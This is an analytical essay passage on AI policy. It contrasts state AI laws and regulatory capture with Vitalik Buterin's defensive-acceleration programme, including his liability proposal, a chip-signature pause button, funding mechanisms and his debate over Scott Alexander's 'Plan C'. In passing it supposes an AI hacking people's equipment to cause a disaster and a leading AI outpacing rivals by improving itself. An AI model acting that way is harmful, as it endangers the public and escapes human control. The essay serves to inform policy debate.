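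The state AI laws contain a safeguard against this. New York's main duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. If compliance cost $5 million a year (an invented figure), that would be 1% of revenue for a developer just above the threshold and 0.01% for one with $50 billion. The largest companies would still have an advantage, but a start-up below the threshold would pay nothing.

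The cost of complying with a patchwork of state laws depends on how much the laws differ. A company that meets one state's 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents will also meet California's 15-day deadline, as long as both states want the same events reported. CSIS sees an emerging consensus around published safety frameworks, which should keep the extra cost of complying with each new state's law fairly low. The industry's complaint will become much stronger if states start to impose incompatible requirements.

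Regulation cannot be the main reason so few companies build frontier models. In 2023, Verdon named five developers to show Fridman that competition was healthy. In June 2026, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) put the number of frontier labs at roughly five, even though most binding American rules had not yet taken effect. The enormous cost of computing is a more likely explanation. Social media also became concentrated under light regulation, partly because Facebook bought Instagram and WhatsApp.

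Changing owners did not solve the problem at Twitter either, because one person still controlled what millions of users saw. Verdon credited Musk's purchase with restoring free speech there. But in February 2023 the newsletter Platformer reported that engineers had changed the ranking software to promote Musk's posts to everyone, after one of his posts got less attention than one by President Biden.

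Some regulation spreads control more widely. The EU requires very large platforms to offer a feed that does not rely on profiling the user. Utah's Digital Choice Act of 2025 requires social networks to let people take their data and connections to a rival, which should help new companies compete.

Verdon is right that large AI companies try to write their own rules. In October 2026 Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to legislators. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might make dangerous models harder to block. This looks like an attempt at regulatory capture, but through weaker rules rather than the heavy ones Verdon had warned about.

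He also expected auditing firms to appear without any law, because customers would want proof that products were reliable. Some developers did invite outside evaluators. But in late 2026 the White House still felt it necessary to give frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors, as Hashim, Irwin and Ford report.

### Whether the rules came earlier this time

Governments have taken far fewer years to act on AI than on social media. The EU passed the Digital Services Act 18 years after Facebook launched, but it passed the AI Act less than two years after ChatGPT's release. American states began to pass broad limits on children's use of social media about 18 years after Facebook launched, while California passed SB 53 less than three years after ChatGPT's release.

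But ChatGPT also spread much faster than Facebook. When California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025, more than 700 million people used ChatGPT each week. Facebook reached 700 million monthly users in 2011, after seven years, so California acted when ChatGPT's audience was roughly as large as Facebook's was then.

An early law also needs people to enforce it. The Institute for Security and Technology warns that a requirement to test models before release would be only as effective as the federal testing centre's ability to keep up with every new model.

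## Vitalik Buterin's alternative: defensive technology first

Vitalik Buterin is more interested in what AI companies should build than in what they should disclose, which is the main focus of state AI laws. He is an unusual critic of effective accelerationism (e/acc) because he also wants technology to advance faster. He describes his own programme, defensive acceleration (d/acc), as a more selective "subspecies of e/acc".

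### Direction as well as speed

Buterin published *My techno-optimism* (2023) a month after Andreessen's manifesto and agrees with much of it. He points to a century of rising life expectancy, thinks delaying technology by even a decade would do enormous harm, and says the American drug regulator is far too willing to hold back treatments.

Buterin disagrees that markets will find the good directions just by maximizing profit, and he cites environmental examples. The ozone layer is recovering because governments signed the Montreal Protocol. Solar panels improved so much because concern about the climate led engineers to work on them and governments to fund the research. Buterin credits these successes to deliberate effort, not to an unstoppable "techno-capital machine".

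Companies seeking profit can underinvest in useful technology. A café that installs an air filter, for example, protects its customers and everyone they would have infected later, but those other people pay the café nothing, so it will buy less filtering than everyone together would want. Some defensive technology still attracts investors. The start-up investor Entrepreneur First created a programme for it, and 80,000 Hours, which interviewed Buterin, reports that founders get 12 weeks' living expenses in exchange for giving the firm an option to invest $250,000 in their company.

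A weakness of the environmental examples is that people repaired the damage after it appeared. This works for smog but not for a disaster that leaves nobody able to make repairs. Buterin thinks superintelligent AI could cause such a disaster, so he wants defences in place beforehand.

### What makes a technology defensive

Buterin says a technology favours attack if it makes acting against other people's interests easier, and defence if it makes such acts easier to withstand. He prefers defences that work without a powerful central authority. His model is Switzerland, where mountains discourage invaders and much of the power belongs to the cantons and to voters in referendums. People who cannot protect themselves are more likely to end up under a strong ruler who promises to protect them.

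He distinguishes four kinds of defence.

| Kind | Protects against | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Large-scale physical | Wars and disasters that cut off supplies | Starlink's satellite internet, which helped keep Ukraine connected |
| Biological | Pandemics | Air filters |
| Cyber | Hackers | A chip that stays secure even if the rest of the phone is hacked |
| Information | Falsehoods and scams | Community Notes on X |

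The last two differ in how easily people agree who the attacker is. Everyone can see that someone emptying a stranger's bank account is a thief, but people often disagree about which political claims are false.

Community Notes, which adds users' corrections to posts, favours notes that people across the political spectrum approve of. Suppose 1,000 left-wing and 200 right-wing users rate two notes. The first gets approval from 900 on the left and 20 on the right, and the second from 600 and 130. The first is more popular, by 920 votes to 730, but only 10% of the right approves of it. The second has majority support on both sides, so it is the better candidate. This method rewards agreement between people who usually disagree, unlike Facebook's engagement ranking, which rewarded posts that started arguments.

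Biological defence is easier to put into numbers. In *d/acc* (2025), a follow-up essay, Buterin imagines a pandemic in 2042. Buildings already filter their air, and 60% of people wear a mask when a pocket tester detects the virus and stay at home if they test positive. Suppose each infected person would normally infect three others, filtering halves that to 1.5, and the precautions prevent 70% of infections among people who take them. Each case then leads to:

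1.5 × (1 − 0.6 × 0.7) = 0.87 new cases

In this scenario, 1,000 cases would have shrunk to about 250 after ten rounds of infection, without anyone having to order people indoors. With filters alone, they would have grown to nearly 58,000.

Some of Buterin's examples fit the idea less well. His category of defence includes tools that help well-meaning people reach agreement, and he concedes that critics could fairly call this "shoehorning".

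### Slowing the dangerous technologies

Buterin found one reply most compelling, from people who work on AI safety. They argued that if AGI is three years away and superintelligence another three, there is no time to put filters in every building and secure every computer, so governments would also have to slow the dangerous technology. Buterin admitted in 2025 that his first essay had offered no specific way to do this, and he suggested two.

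One of Buterin's proposals is legal liability. He would hold users liable first, because they decide what to do with an AI, but he accepts that many could not pay for a catastrophe and that the companies that build and run AI systems should be liable too. He also suggests holding people liable if an AI hacks their equipment and uses it to cause a disaster. This seems harsh on a small firm that is itself a victim, but it would give every firm a strong reason to secure its computers.

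The other is a pause button, which he would support only if liability looked too weak. Industrial AI chips would stop working unless they received signatures every week from three international bodies, at least one without military ties. The signatures would authorise every chip or none, so no government could exempt its own army. The aim would be to cut the world's computing power by 90–99% for a year or two at a critical moment. Buterin calls both measures stopgaps, because in five years a laptop will probably be able to do what takes a supercomputer today.

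Buterin has continued to move in this direction, and by November 2026 he was backing a slowdown in the race to build AI data centres, according to Francis (2026) in *Crypto Bubble Check*. Accelerationists who measure progress by energy use would find that hard to accept from a "subspecies" of their movement.

### The debate with Verdon

Buterin's debate with Verdon, which a16z crypto first released on 25 March 2026, lasted 98 minutes. Eddy Lazzarin, the firm's chief technology officer, and Shaw Walters, founder of the AI company Eliza Labs, joined them. The discussion opened with thermodynamics, and much of the rest was about whether anyone can steer acceleration.

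Buterin can argue for steering technology without refuting Verdon's physics. Even if nature favours civilisations that use more energy, people can still choose which technologies to use. The Montreal Protocol changed the chemicals used in refrigerators, and the economy kept growing. Verdon could reply that replacing a refrigerant is much easier than steering AI, which affects nearly every industry and has uses nobody can list in advance.

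Buterin and Verdon both fear a world in which a few companies or governments control AI, and both support open-source software. *Can Decentralized Tech Stop AI’s Power Monopoly?*, a second-hand account of their debate, reports that Verdon believes broad, competitive progress spreads power faster than regulation or technical safeguards can concentrate it. Buterin wants people to build decentralised defences deliberately. The account quotes neither man, so it is a better guide to their general positions than to what they said.

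Buterin's experience with Ethereum counts against relying on competition alone. The network is safer if no single program runs most of it, because a bug in a dominant program could affect most of the network at once. One program, Prysm, once ran more than 70% of the network. Its share fell below 45%, but Buterin writes in *My techno-optimism* that this took coordinated effort and did not happen automatically through the market. He expects a balance between rival AIs to be even less stable, since the strongest might improve itself and leave the others behind.

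But decentralised software also has limits. According to the account of the debate, training a leading model takes tens of thousands of specialised chips, and only a few organisations can afford them. A blockchain, the kind of shared record that Ethereum keeps, does not change this. And if people use digital tokens to vote on how to govern AI, a rich company can buy more votes.

According to the same account, Verdon worries that stopping to build safeguards would let less scrupulous developers pull ahead. Buterin shares the worry to some extent. In the 2025 essay he writes that a strategy of only slowing AI down is unstable, because whoever cheats most will get ahead.

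### How it answers the three objections

Defensive acceleration deals best with the objection that energy use is not the same as human flourishing. Buterin judges a technology by whether it leaves people safer and freer, and he openly starts from the belief that humanity is good instead of trying to derive it from physics. But safety and freedom are much harder to measure than energy use, and he offers no way to compare a vaccine with a better password system.

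His hopes for the distant future also overlap with Verdon's. Buterin thinks people may eventually have to connect their brains to computers, and perhaps upload their minds, to avoid becoming the pets of superintelligent machines. But he wants this so that humans keep control of their lives, whereas the e/acc founders say they have no particular loyalty to biological life.

Buterin's approach only partly addresses present harms. One of xAI's neighbours in Southaven already uses earplugs against the noise, but when a company knows it is causing harm, it is fairer for the company to reduce that harm than for its neighbours to defend themselves. Defensive tools could still help the neighbours prove their case. Balvi, a fund that Buterin supports, has paid for cheap air-quality testing to fight disease, and similar monitors for nitrogen oxides could show what people near the turbines are breathing.

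The proposal also fits some of the problems of social media and chatbots better than others. Community Notes lets users correct a public falsehood, but other people can't correct what a companion chatbot says in a private conversation because they can't see it. Users also have to want a defensive tool, and a teenager who has fallen in love with a chatbot is unlikely to install protection against it.

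Liability for users would not have helped in the Character.AI cases, because the users were the people harmed. It better suits the case of Grok's sexualised images of women, because users asked for the images and other people suffered. For companion chatbots, Buterin's willingness to hold companies liable too matters more than his preference for starting with users.

### Tools for attack and defence

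Many technologies serve both attack and defence, but Buterin argues that unclear cases do not make the distinction between the two useless. People disagree about whether high taxes reduce or increase freedom, but they still find "freedom" a useful idea. He classes nuclear weapons as favouring attack and nuclear power as neutral.

This is a reasonable answer for nuclear power, but software is harder to classify. Suppose attackers need 60 days to find a flaw in a program. Its developers need 20 days to find it and another 30 to get the repair to every user, so everyone is safe by day 50. If a new AI tool lets both sides find the flaw in two days, the repair still takes 30 days to reach everyone, so attackers can exploit the flaw from day 2 to day 32.

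The tool is equally good for both sides but has helped the attackers, because installing repairs did not get faster. Someone who wanted to favour defence would work on faster installation first, or give developers the tool a month before anyone else. Whether a technology favours defence can therefore depend on the order in which things arrive. This partly supports Buterin's view that speed is not enough, but it also makes his categories difficult for a government to write into law.

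### Choosing the direction

Someone has to decide which technologies to speed up. Verdon distrusts central authorities, and Buterin largely does too. In 2023 Buterin ran nine small online polls asking whether people would rather see advanced AI delayed by ten years or controlled by a single group with a ten-year head start. In every poll most respondents chose delay, and in seven they did so by at least two to one. People who answer Buterin's polls are probably more suspicious of central power than most, so the results are weak evidence of what the public thinks.

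Buterin would rather let many people choose by funding projects. In quadratic funding, which he helped to develop, a project's total depends on the number of its supporters as well as how much they give:

total = (√c₁ + √c₂ + … )²

Each *c* is one person's contribution. If 100 people give $1 each, the project is entitled to $10,000, and a common fund pays the difference. If one person gives $100, the project gets only $100. Organisers scale the totals down if the common fund is too small.

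Buterin acknowledges that this can become a popularity contest, in which a visible app does better than the obscure software it depends on. His newer method, deep funding, asks jurors to compare two projects at a time and say how much more one contributed to a particular result. AI models then estimate the answers for all the other pairs, and the organisers give the most weight to the models that agree best with the jurors. He prefers narrow questions because people answer broad ones badly. In one study, people offered roughly $80 to save birds, whether there were 2,000 birds or 200,000.

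These methods partly meet Verdon's objection, because no official picks the winners. The pause button does not, because the chips would need signatures from all three bodies, and any one of them could shut down most of the world's AI by withholding its own. Buterin would accept that danger in an emergency, but the bodies would hold the power before the emergency began.

### Rivals who keep going

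Buterin can argue that much of his programme needs no agreement with rivals, since an air filter works against a virus no matter who made the virus. This is an important advantage over a pause, which needs either an agreement or control of the chips. He also expects governments to exempt their armed forces from ordinary safety rules.

The blogger Scott Alexander has a different plan in case the race continues. *Against SURA* (Alexander, 2026) proposes that the leading safety-minded companies stop together for as long as their joint lead allows, use the time for safety research, and release a superintelligent AI just before a less careful rival could. Alexander calls this Plan C and prefers a global pause if one is possible. SURA, short for "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness", is the opposing view that people at these companies should simply stop and warn the world. Alexander objects that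 it offers "no plan for what happens if race dynamics continue anyway".

Buterin answered in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) that Plan C is effectively the same as openly racing for dominance, because in both cases people who consider themselves the good side build dangerous AI first. According to EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026), he added that several companies could adopt the plan at once, and each might then treat the others' progress as a threat. This is a good objection, since Alexander's six months would shrink as soon as a second company decided the first was not careful enough.

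Buterin suggests spreading defensive tools widely and dividing a powerful model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works, among several countries so that no single organisation holds them all. He also sympathises with companies that publish their weights for anyone to use. Dividing weights and publishing them both prevent a monopoly, but a divided model can still be switched off, while a published one can't be recalled once thousands of people have downloaded it, even if it proves dangerous.
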